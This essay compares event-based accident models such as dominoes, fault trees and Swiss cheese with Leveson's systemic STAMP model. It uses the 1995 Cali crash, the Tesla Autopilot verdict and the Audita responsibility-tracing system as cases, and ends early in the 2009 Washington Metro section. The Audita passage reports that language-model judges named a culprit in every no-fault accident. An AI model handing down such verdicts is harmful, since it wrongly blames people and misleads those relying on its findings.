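# Event-based and systemic accident models, and how each handles automated control in transport

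## Two ways of explaining an accident

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators use one to work out why a train or an aircraft crashed, and engineers use one to prevent crashes when they design new trains, though many of them don't realise they are using a model. Transport safety has two competing families of model. Event-based models explain an accident as a sequence of failures, errors and other events, with branches where several of them had to coincide. Systemic models explain an accident by how the people, machines and organisations in a system control one another, and where that control was too weak. The best known systemic model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2004.

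The choice of model shapes an inquiry from the start because it determines what investigators treat as evidence. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* points out that a model can filter out some events and conditions, or can lead investigators to consider factors they would otherwise omit. For example, a car might run into the back of a slow lorry while using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap from the vehicle in front. An investigator who thinks in chains of events would ask for the times at which the brakes came on, the condition of the brakes, any fault codes from the radar, and the driver's phone records. If every part turned out to be sound, only the driver would be left to blame. An investigator who thinks in terms of control would also ask what the dashboard was showing, what the handbook told the driver about traffic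 the system could not handle, which situations the manufacturer had tested, and what proof the regulator had required. Some of this additional evidence disappears quickly, and investigators collect it only if they already think it matters.

### Dominoes, trees and slices of cheese

The event-based approach goes back to factory safety. For his book on industrial accidents, H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut, reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, most of which came from plant managers, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. *Linear and Latent Failure Models*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, credits him with being the first to state clearly, in 1931, the idea that an accident comes at the end of a fixed sequence of events.

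Heinrich pictured five dominoes in a row: a person's ancestry and social environment, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Removing the third domino keeps the last two standing, so he told accident-prevention engineers to concentrate on unsafe acts and hazards. He knew that the dominoes made the sequence look more certain than it was. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, quotes a passage from the 1941 edition of his book in which Heinrich concedes that a person with inherited or acquired faults may never act unsafely, and that an unsafe act may not lead to an accident.

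Engineers later let the sequence branch. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, gives the example of a pressure tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, and the weakened tank bursts when the operating pressure is too high, throwing fragments that hit equipment or people. The burst requires both weak metal and excess pressure, which a fault tree shows as an AND. The fault tree starts from the burst and works backwards through ANDs and ORs to the failures that could produce it, and an analyst who knows how often each part fails can estimate the probability of the burst. An event tree starts from the moisture and works forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. With either tree, the analyst can look for a remedy at each event, such as a desiccant to keep out moisture, a stainless steel coating, or a screen around the tank. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*,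 agrees that this works well for a simple physical system like the tank.

The most famous picture in this tradition is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his interest in error to the early 1970s, when a howling cat distracted him in a kitchen and he spooned cat food into his teapot, then noticed that the slip was not random. After several disasters in the 1980s, including Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, he turned from slips to organisations. Inquiries kept finding that an operator's mistake explained little on its own. Reason compared the background conditions to pathogens that sit in a body long before disease breaks out. In 1987 John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. The planes represented defence in depth, the nuclear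 industry's practice of placing several barriers between a hazard and the public. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested the cheese a few years later, and Reason published the familiar version in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

In the Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The slices include the convention for marking left and right on scans, signing the correct site when the surgeon and patient first meet, and a further check in the operating room. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and violations by people at the front line. Others are latent conditions, such as thin staffing or a badly written procedure,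 which may lie dormant for years. In the cruise-control crash, the slices could be the automatic braking, the warning chime and the driver, and the driver slice would have a hole because the dealer never explained the system.

### When nothing breaks

The tank and the cheese both depend on something failing. Leveson's case for a new model starts with accidents in which nothing does.

In a component-failure accident, one or more parts stop doing what their designers specified. A seal may leak or a sensor die, and one failure may cause another. In a system accident, a term Leveson takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, every part can meet its specification, and the loss results from how the parts interact. Her standard example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water into a condenser that cooled the reaction. The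 programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything it controlled as it was. It did this when a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil. But catalyst had just been added and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. The computer had followed its specification, so making it more reliable would not have prevented the accident.

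The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was lost in the same way. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, even though the legs and the software both met their requirements.

Engineers say that a part has failed when it does not perform its intended function under the conditions its designers assumed. Leveson observes that if a driver brakes too late to miss the car in front, nobody says that the brakes failed. Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its requirements, while safety is the absence of accidents. Either is possible without the other.

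An event chain can still count a bad specification as the failed part if the analyst adds an event for the writing of the wrong instruction. Leveson grants that a designer's decision could be added this way, but says she has never seen anyone do it. She does find fault trees with a box marked "Software Fails", from which a designer learns nothing about what to change. Her evidence is forty years of her own experience as an engineer, not a survey.

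### Safety as a problem of control

STAMP starts from safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold to keep the system out of danger. For adaptive cruise control, one constraint is that the car must never get closer to the vehicle ahead than the distance it needs to slow down safely. For the English reactor, the constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does, so the programmers needed to ensure that the software always opened the water valve first. In STAMP, an accident means that the system did not enforce a constraint, and a broken part is one of several possible reasons.

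Enforcement happens in a control loop, in which a controller issues a control action to a process, receives feedback about the process, and then issues its next action. In the car, the controller is the cruise-control software, the control actions are requests to brake or accelerate, the process is the car's movement along the road, and the feedback comes from the radar and the wheel-speed sensors. Leveson takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby a list of what any controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of the process.

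Analysts applying STAMP to automation rely mostly on that last item, the process model. In a human controller it is the mental model. It contains the required relationships between the variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change. A simple thermostat needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a great many. The cruise control's model might include only whether there is a vehicle ahead, how far away it is, and how fast the gap is closing. Feedback keeps these values up to date. If the radar loses the lorry on a bend, the values describe an empty road and the software accelerates to the set speed, which would be correct if the road were empty.

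The driver forms a second loop around the first one. She supervises the software, so she needs a model of both the traffic and the automation. If she switched the system off a minute ago by touching the brake pedal and didn't notice, she will expect the car to slow down when it won't. Designers can build such errors into the feedback. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and the indicator showed that it had moved when it had not, because the designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve.

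Loops like these form the levels of a safety control structure. The manufacturer sets limits on what the cruise-control software may do, writes the handbook, and receives complaints and crash reports. A regulator sets standards for the manufacturer, a legislature gives the regulator its powers and funding, and each needs feedback from the level below. Leveson builds on the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose AcciMap diagrams also run from equipment up to government, and adds a hierarchy for development alongside the one for operation. Delays matter in both. A standard can take years to write, and when technology changes quickly, the lower levels have to make up for rules that have not been written yet. At any level, a controller may give a bad command, something may go wrong in carrying out a command, or feedback may be missing or misleading.

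Whether a control action is safe usually depends on the situation. Hard braking that prevents a collision with the lorry in front may cause one with the van behind. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the STAMP-based method for finding hazards before an accident, therefore sorts unsafe control actions by how they lead to a hazard. The four types apply to both the software and the driver.

| Type of unsafe control action | By the cruise-control software | By the driver |
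|---|---|---|
| Missing when the situation requires it | Requests no braking as the car closes on a slow lorry | Does not brake, thinking that the system will |
| Given when it creates a hazard | Brakes hard for a harmless road sign with a van close behind | Presses the accelerator and overrides braking that the car needs |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Requests braking when the gap is already too short | Takes over after the last moment at which braking would help |
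| Stopped too soon or held too long | Releases the brakes while the lorry is still slowing | Lifts off the brake as soon as the warning chime stops |

The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time, such as braking or steering. Every entry in the table could occur in a car with no defective parts.

### What becomes of the machine and the operator

Event-chain models treat automation as a component, and the analyst mainly asks whether it worked or failed. In the Swiss cheese model, it is a slice with or without a hole. A person appears either as the source of an error or as a barrier that should have caught someone else's, and the same pilot or driver can be both in a single report. STAMP treats both people and programs as controllers. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that both kinds of controller issue control actions according to their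 beliefs about the current state of the system. For software, "beliefs" is a figure of speech for the values of some variables, but it is useful because an analyst can ask of both controllers what state they took the process to be in and how they came to be wrong.

Her example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and gas built up. The liquid in an attached vessel rose above its limit, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Meanwhile, the operators added heat. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

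One could describe this accident as operators overheating a reactor and not responding to its alarms, and Leveson says that most accident reports would stop about there. She also describes what the operators believed. They thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, and no display showed them how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They also believed the catalyst was harmless with ethylbenzene. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The designers had configured the process control system for normal running, so it gave the operators little or no help with a start-up, and it did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became dangerous. The protective equipment all worked as designed.

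The investigators' accident model may also have affected what evidence they collected at Moerdijk. The official report gives no reason why the control system lacked an emergency stop, and Leveson suggests that investigators with a control view of the accident could have asked the designers. Still, good investigators can collect more evidence than their model requires. Leveson praises the Dutch Safety Board, which wrote the report, for going well beyond a list of failures, and her own analysis draws on its findings.

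### The quarrel over Swiss cheese

Specialists disagree about whether Reason's Swiss cheese model is event-based or systemic. Leveson considers it another chain-of-events model. She argues that dominoes, slices of cheese and boxes with arrows differ only in how they are drawn, and that in all of them each failure is necessary and sufficient for the next. She thinks the Swiss cheese model is even a step back from an ordinary chain, because it dwells on human error and has no clear way to show that several causes had to occur together.

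She also objects that it treats the slices as independent. In 1984 a chemical plant at Bhopal in India released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant had a scrubber, a flare tower, a refrigeration unit and other defences against a leak, but cost-cutting had undermined them together. The scrubber and flare tower were out of service for lack of maintenance, and managers had turned off the refrigeration. Multiplying the small chances of each device failing would have made the disaster seem practically impossible.

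Hopkins, of the Australian National University, thinks she has misread the model on every main point. A falling domino knocks over the next one, but a hole in one slice does nothing to the slice behind it, and the next defence is normally expected to hold. Each failed barrier is therefore a necessary cause of the accident but not a sufficient one. As for organisations, a drawing in Reason's 1997 book, with a triangle underneath the slices, traces unsafe acts back to workplace conditions and from there to the organisation. It also shows a separate path by which latent conditions weaken a defence without any front-line error. Hopkins cites the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, to which no unsafe act by the crew contributed. He grants that real barriers often depend on one another but denies that this is the fault of the model.

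Hopkins has the stronger argument about the comparison with dominoes. Leveson's objections conflict here, because if the slices are independent, the failure of one cannot be sufficient for the failure of the next. The strength of the objection about independence depends largely on which drawing is meant. The bare row of slices does not show how a budget cut could open holes in all of them, whereas the version with the triangle at least directs an investigator towards the organisation. Larouzee and Le Coze complain that, as far as they know, the critics address only the simplified drawing of 2000. A version from 1995 had two-way arrows for feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks, much like STAMP. But Reason soon abandoned that version and almost nobody used it, so it is a weak defence of the drawing that everybody uses.

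Their main argument for calling Swiss cheese systemic is that it covers the whole organisation, including senior decision-makers, while narrower accounts stop at the front line. Erik Hollnagel, another safety theorist, places it between the two types, as a "complex linear" model that combines latent conditions with unsafe acts but still adds them up along a line. The picture is loosely defined, which helps to keep the debate going. Larouzee and Le Coze report a 2005 questionnaire by Perneger in which only half of the health professionals who regularly used the model understood the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Safeguard's *Pure reason* criticises the picture as static because it shows holes without explaining how they grew, although Reason did once add a mouse nibbling at one of the slices.

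The Swiss cheese model has a more telling gap when applied to automated control, and it is not among the five criticisms that Hopkins answers. The familiar diagram shows no commands, feedback or process model, so it would not have helped anyone to find beforehand the reactor's instruction to leave everything as it was. The model could still cover that accident if the instruction were classed as a latent condition.

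Leveson most recently described STAMP, in 2026, as an extension of the failure view that keeps the older models' assumptions about causes. Engineers still have to control component failures, along with other causes of accidents. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the accident analysis method built on STAMP, includes a step for recording the chain of events that led directly to the loss. But STAMP replaces the older definition of risk, the probability and severity of failures, with how much power the controls have to enforce the safety constraints. That is a judgement about a whole design, so an engineer who must give a regulator a failure rate for a brake valve will still want a fault tree.

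## The Cali crash of 1995 and the choice of a cause

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 from Miami flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, with all its systems working. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on the Boeing 757. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), from the investigation by Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, contains a timeline accurate almost to the second. Much of it concerns the flight management computer, which stores routes and radio beacons and can steer the aircraft along the route the pilots enter.

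The flight had left about two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time. Cali lies in a long, narrow valley with mountains of up to 14,000 feet on either side, and its approach controller had no radar. He cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon north of the airport. The captain set the computer to fly direct to Cali, which removed every point in between from the display, including Tulua. A minute later the controller offered a straight-in landing from the north. The pilots had prepared to land from the other direction, but they accepted after a four-second exchange. They had to find another chart, set up another approach and descend quickly, and they kept looking for Tulua, which was no longer on the display and was soon behind them.

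The new approach led to Rozo, a beacon close to the runway. The chart marked Rozo with the letter R, but in the computer R meant Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, about 130 miles from Cali. A pilot typed R into the computer and confirmed it. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending, before the crew turned back towards the line of the runway. By then a ridge was in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The pilots applied full power and pulled up, but they did not retract the speedbrakes (panels on the wings that slow an aircraft). The aircraft hit trees at about 8,900 feet.

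The letter R had two meanings because the Colombian government had given it to both beacons. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the database for the aircraft's computer, assigned R to Romeo, the Bogotá beacon, because Bogotá is the larger city. When the company tried to enter Rozo as R too, its computer rejected the entry because two beacons in one country could not share an identifier. Jeppesen then followed an industry standard and used the full name, so a pilot who wanted Rozo had to type all four letters. Investigators could reconstruct this because one circuit card from the aircraft's computer had survived with its memory intact, and R was still in the route.

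### Seven explanations for one keystroke

Leveson used Cali in her 2004 paper to show how much freedom an investigator has in choosing a cause. Nobody disputes that a pilot asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach and that a pilot later typed R, but she listed seven explanations of how the first event led to the second.

Two of the possible causes are actions the captain took in the cockpit. In the rush to descend, he entered the beacon without having the other pilot verify it, as was usual. He also changed course without checking the effect on the flight path. A pilot with time to look at the map could have seen a warning there. In simulator tests after the crash, typing R produced a dashed white line that ran off the map towards the east-northeast, and the line turned solid once the pilot confirmed the change.

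Another two concern the equipment. The chart and the computer used different identifiers for the same beacon. According to Leveson, the computer also gave the pilot no feedback that the first beacon on its list was not the closest one with that identifier. The simulator tests do not fit this second explanation well. The computer listed beacons in order of distance, and Romeo came first because it was the closest one stored as R. Rozo was not on the list. A pilot who assumed that the nearest R would be at the top was right about the list, so the problem was more with the naming than with the display.

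The rest of Leveson's explanations are about organisations. American Airlines had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers or trained them adequately in how the computer set its priorities. Jeppesen had not told airlines how its database differed from its charts, although a Jeppesen executive wrote to the investigators that the company's manual explained most of the naming rules. The last explanation, that no single worldwide standard governed the companies that supplied these databases, is debatable too. Jeppesen got the full name for Rozo by applying ARINC 424, a standard that airlines, manufacturers and regulators had been developing since 1973.

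Leveson writes that each of the seven, by formal logic, fully explains the sequence, but this is too strong if taken literally, because each explanation works only in combination with several of the others. For example, typing R without a check and a mismatch between the chart and the computer are each harmless without the other. This makes it harder to choose a cause, because logic identifies only a group of conditions that were enough together and gives no grounds for calling one of them "the cause" and the others circumstances.

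Simmon (1998), in *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned*, found 27 errors in the same crash, so seven is not the full count. Leveson's list leaves out the controller, who told investigators in a second interview that the crew's request to fly to Tulua had made no sense to him. He would have said so to Spanish-speaking pilots, but he knew too little English beyond the standard phrases to tell this crew.

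### Where the tracing stops

An investigator working backwards from the impact can always look for an earlier cause, so the "root cause" is wherever the investigator chooses to stop. Leveson argues that when the purpose is to assign blame, the search usually ends at the first person or thing that it seems appropriate to blame. In her review of aerospace accidents involving software, most investigators had stopped at the operators without finding out why the operators had made their errors.

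The Cali investigators came close to a systemic explanation but ultimately blamed the crew. They wrote that the crew's errors were not causal individually but had interacted to cause the accident. A page later they concluded that "flightcrew actions caused the accident". Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes, all about the crew, beginning with poor planning of the approach and inadequate use of automation. It listed the deleted beacons and the mismatched names only among the contributing factors, which Aviation Safety Network reproduces.

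An investigator who traces the crash only as far as the keyboard entry will blame a careless pilot. Tracing it further back leads to a database that listed a beacon under an unexpected name, and then to a government that gave two beacons the same letter. The official probable causes and contributing factors omit the government's part, though the investigators knew of it from Jeppesen's letter. Aeronautica Civil, which investigated the crash, is part of that government. There is no evidence that this affected the findings, but a reader could reasonably ask why the investigation did not trace the causes further.

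Investigators looked further for remedies than for causes. Aeronautica Civil asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require terrain on approach charts and to make manufacturers keep intermediate points on the display after a "direct to" command. Boeing had already written that software change, but the accident aircraft did not have it. FAA's *Boeing 757-223* follows the same pattern, attributing the crash to human error by the crew but crediting it with prompting the rule that transport aircraft must carry terrain warning systems. These systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so they would work just as well for a crew who had typed the right letters but got lost for another reason.

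In her 2026 paper, Leveson gives a reason to keep tracing causes further back. She sorts them into three levels: the events, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions to exist. Events tend to be unique to one accident, but a systemic factor, such as poor feedback from operations or weak management of change, can contribute to many losses across an industry. Fixing it therefore prevents more of them. This is a good rule for deciding where to stop looking for causes when the aim is prevention, but it doesn't help a victim's family decide whom to sue.

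### From cause to responsibility

Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, which counts a factor as a cause of some harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Flight 965 would not have turned east when it did without the letter R. The letter R would have called up the right beacon if the names had matched. The detour to the east would not have ended in a crash if the crew had not decided to keep descending. All three factors pass the test, and so do others.

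The test breaks down when causes duplicate one another. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote passes, because he would have won without it, and so it seems that nobody's vote caused his victory. Their solution is to ask whether the vote would have been decisive if some other things had been different, and then to count how many. If a factor is a cause in this wider sense, its degree of responsibility is

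1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor alone. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides before the result hangs on a single vote, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, nobody else has to switch, k is 0, and each of the six winning voters scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0, since they did not cause the result.

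The same calculation works for accidents. Suppose two air traffic controllers radio the same wrong heading to an aircraft, and either message would be enough to send it into a hillside. Neither message passes the "but for" test. Each would be decisive without the other, and removing the other is one change, so each scores 1/2. People seem to reason in roughly this way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged the members of a group that had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did.

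But the measure has nothing to say about most chains of events. Suppose an accident needed n separate conditions, so that

accident = A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ

Removing any one condition prevents the accident without any other change, so k is 0 and every condition scores 1. At Cali, the unchecked entry, the mismatched names and the continued descent each score 1. The number of links does not affect the scores, because they are not shares of a total. The Swiss cheese model has the same problem, since if an accident needs a hole in every slice, every hole scores 1.

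A cause scores less than 1 only if something else could have taken its place. Someone whose carelessness was necessary for a crash scores 1, but would have scored 1/2 if somebody else had been careless enough to cause it independently. This makes sense as a measure of how much a system depended on one component, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance. It is an odd measure of how much someone should answer for, because a careless person's score drops when someone else's carelessness would also have caused the crash.

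They have a separate measure for blame, which takes into account what the person knew. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

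If the captain at Cali saw one chance in a hundred that R would bring up the wrong beacon with fatal results, his blame for typing it would be 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. If he had studied the dashed line on the map, he would have known that the aircraft was about to head for Bogotá, and judged by that knowledge, his blame is close to 1. Both figures are correct. Chockler and Halpern point out that some legal theories have used what a person actually knew and others what he should have known, and that lawyers argue over which applies.

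In STAMP terms, blame depends on the controller's process model and on how good that model should have been. Blame can therefore differ between two parties who both score 1 for responsibility, such as the captain and Jeppesen, whose computer had rejected the second R. But someone must first decide what each party should have known, which the causal model does not specify.

### Investigators and juries

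Aviation law is meant to keep this question away from investigators. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the accident investigation rules of the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ends its investigations with a formal statement of probable cause, but section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of a Board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Litigants can generally still use the factual reports of the Board's investigators, so the bar mainly excludes the Board's analysis and its conclusion about the cause.

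In his first interview, the Cali controller told investigators that there had been no language difficulties. Only later did he admit that he had found the crew's request illogical and hadn't been able to tell them so. That admission was valuable for safety because it exposed a weakness in how controllers and foreign crews talk to each other, but it would also have been useful to anyone suing his employer. A witness who expects his statements to be used in court therefore has a reason to withhold such an admission.

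Readers can still find blame in a probable cause, even when the investigation is separate from any lawsuit. The phrase "the flightcrew's failure" implies fault whatever the document's purpose, and the courts will take up the matter anyway. French criminal courts, for example, tried Air France and Airbus over the loss of Air France 447.

After Cali, US courts divided the fault in two rounds. When one passenger's family sued, a federal judge ruled before the trial that the pilots had committed wilful misconduct. That left the jury to decide only the amount of damages, which it set at $565,000. A federal appeals court overturned this because the jury should have decided the question of fault (CBS News, *Cali Crash Case Overturned*). The judge had, in effect, applied a stopping rule that would also have prevented later juries from considering the cause of the crash.

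American Airlines then sued Jeppesen and Honeywell, which had made the flight management computer. The airline had already paid $300 million to victims and their families, FlightGlobal reported, and it wanted the two companies to pay part of that. After a nine-week trial, a federal jury in Miami held American 75% responsible, Jeppesen 17% and Honeywell 8%, according to CBS News' *Jury*. Jeppesen's share of the $300 million would be $51 million, and Honeywell's would be $24 million.

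These percentages cannot measure causation, because if the crew's error and the defective product were both necessary for the crash, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The jury was comparing how badly each company had behaved, which requires a judgment about what each owed the passengers. The percentages also had to add up to 100, and the jury divided them among the three companies, leaving nothing for the FAA or for the Colombian government, whose two beacons shared the identifier R. A lawsuit also has a stopping rule, and it can limit the search for causes to the listed parties.

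A Florida jury faced a similar problem with a car in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane-centring and collision warnings, and the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American site Electrek.

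In an event-chain analysis, the inquiry would seem to end at McGee's dropped phone. The jury also considered Tesla, which had designed and sold the system he was supervising. Electrek considers the verdict important because jurors saw internal Tesla evidence and could weigh how the company had marketed Autopilot. An analyst using STAMP would look for similar evidence, since marketing is one way a driver forms a model of what the automation can do. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite outcome, in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for it.

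In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had sent the Cali case back to a jury. The case was still pending on 9 July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce last updated *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber has asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million if the court multiplies Tesla's $43 million.

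Much of the dispute is about what should follow from a minority share of the fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, and contends that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to punish. Only the second point bears on punitive damages, which punish conduct. A company's share of the responsibility does not determine how bad its conduct was. A company with a third of the responsibility may have behaved worse than a driver with two-thirds, or may have done nothing that deserves punishment.

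### Many causes and who answers for them

An obvious objection to systemic models is that when everyone is found to have contributed to an accident, nobody has to answer for it. If the Cali crash had seven causes or 27, spread over two pilots, an airline, two suppliers and a couple of governments, each of them can blame the others. An airline that would have had to answer for its pilots can point to international standards instead.

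The objection is fair when applied to a bare list of factors. Leveson's list of seven explanations does not show who should have done what. A safety control structure contains more, because an analyst who draws one has to decide which constraint each controller was supposed to enforce, what it had the power to do, and what information reached it. The table below rearranges some of Aeronautica Civil's findings in this way.

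| Controller | Duty | Authority | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilots | Keep to the cleared route and clear of terrain | Could refuse the runway or stop the descent | A map display without terrain, and a chart that showed high ground only as dots with heights |
| The approach controller | Give safe clearances | Could query a request, in limited English | No radar, only the positions that the crew radioed |
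| American Airlines | Prepare pilots for Latin American routes | Could require extra training for Cali, as it did for Bogotá, Quito and La Paz | Training records that showed only pass or fail |
| Jeppesen | Supply charts and a database that pilots can use together | Could warn airlines about Rozo | Its own computer's rejection of the second R |
| The FAA | Oversee the airline's operations | Could inspect flights and demand changes | Inspections that often fell to maintenance specialists, who were not qualified to evaluate crews |
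| The Colombian government | Give beacons usable identifiers | Could choose another letter | The identifiers it had already assigned |

Every party in these findings bears some responsibility. The pilots had the most direct authority, since either of them could have ended the danger by levelling off, and their flight plan warned of critical terrain on the descent. Their feedback was poor but not absent. The controller lacked the means to carry out his duty, so he bears little personal blame, but whoever left the airport without radar has a good deal to explain. Jeppesen had the clearest view of the duplicate letter. Aeronautica Civil praised American's training on the hazards of Latin America, which included a reference guide with a section headed "Know Where You Are!", but the airline's special requirements applied only to airports at high altitude and so did not cover Cali, which is in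 a valley.

The structure can also show that a duty belonged to nobody. Leveson lists the diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes of the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery. She therefore treats blurred responsibility as a defect for the analysis to find, while the objection is that her model creates it. At Cali, somebody needed to make sure that pilots knew the R on their chart was not the R in their computer. Jeppesen thought its manual had covered most of this, and the airline's training had not covered it.

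The reply has limits. Someone has to fill in the column of duties, usually after the accident, and that takes judgement. Jeppesen's entry is the most arguable in the table, and the jury needed a nine-week trial to decide on it and on Honeywell's. Even a complete table doesn't show how much weight to give each party's failure, so it could not have produced the split of 75, 17 and 8 per cent. A court can use the table to decide which questions to put to each party, and to stop a party from avoiding responsibility by blaming the others, but dividing the fault still takes judgement.

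### One record for learning and for blame

Investigators at Cali depended on a circuit card that happened to survive. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose properly recording the evidence in advance for fleets of robots directed by AI systems. They want the same record to support both a blame-free analysis with CAST and a finding about who was responsible.

In their system, every command is a message. The sender signs it digitally, cites the earlier messages it acts on, and states the intended effect. A recorder seals the messages so that nobody can later forge one or delete one undetected. After an accident, the software traces the citations back from the harm and discards any command whose effect never reached the harm. It grades the rest with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, then checks each result by rerunning the incident without the suspected cause.

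Du and Chen run into the same problem with chains. In one of their test cases, an instruction passes through four agents and each of them scores 1. The software tells them apart using a register of duties drawn up beforehand. It marks two agents as conduits because they faithfully passed on what they received, and only one as in breach, because it departed from its instructions. The output follows the four parts of a negligence claim (duty, breach, causation and harm), so an agent can be a cause without being culpable, or negligent without having caused anything.

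They tested the system on simulated incidents whose structure they took mostly from 42 public records of robot accidents. It assigned responsibility without error in all five main types of incident. Language models that acted as judges did much worse, and in accidents that were nobody's fault they named a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. The correct answers came from the same definition of responsibility that the system uses, so its perfect score shows that it calculates properly but doesn't show whether the definition is a good one.

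When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty in the register, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. The choice that used to be implicit in a stopping rule is now written in the register, where people can at least read it and argue about it before an accident. Du and Chen present the output as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability.

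Combining the two purposes also conflicts with the reason for Annex 13. Human supervisors send messages in this system too, and knowing that each one might later be used against them would give them a motive to withhold information, which a robot does not have.

A record of this kind for Flight 965 would have captured the clearances, the captain's readback and the letter R. It would not have captured Jeppesen's decision to store Rozo under its full name, unless somebody had included the making of the database. Du and Chen acknowledge that their software cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel. When they moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, the software failed to attribute some of the responsibility, although it did not shift it onto anyone else. They have not yet tried the system on physical robots.

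## The Washington Metro collision of 2009 and a failed train detector

On 22 June 2009, a detector on Washington, D.C.'s Metrorail network showed an empty track where a train had stopped near Fort Totten station, and the automatic controls drove the next train into it at about 49 mph. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. Event-based models should handle this accident well because a part failed, unlike at Cali, where every system on the aircraft worked.

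### How a track circuit detects a train

Metrorail's main lines consist of about 3,000 electrically separate blocks, each between 39 and 1,565 feet long. Each block is a track circuit, with a transmitter at one end that feeds a coded signal into the rails and a receiver at the other end that picks it up. As long as the signal arrives, it keeps a relay energised in a nearby control room, which indicates that the block is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the signal flows through them instead of reaching the receiver. The relay then drops, which indicates that the block is occupied.

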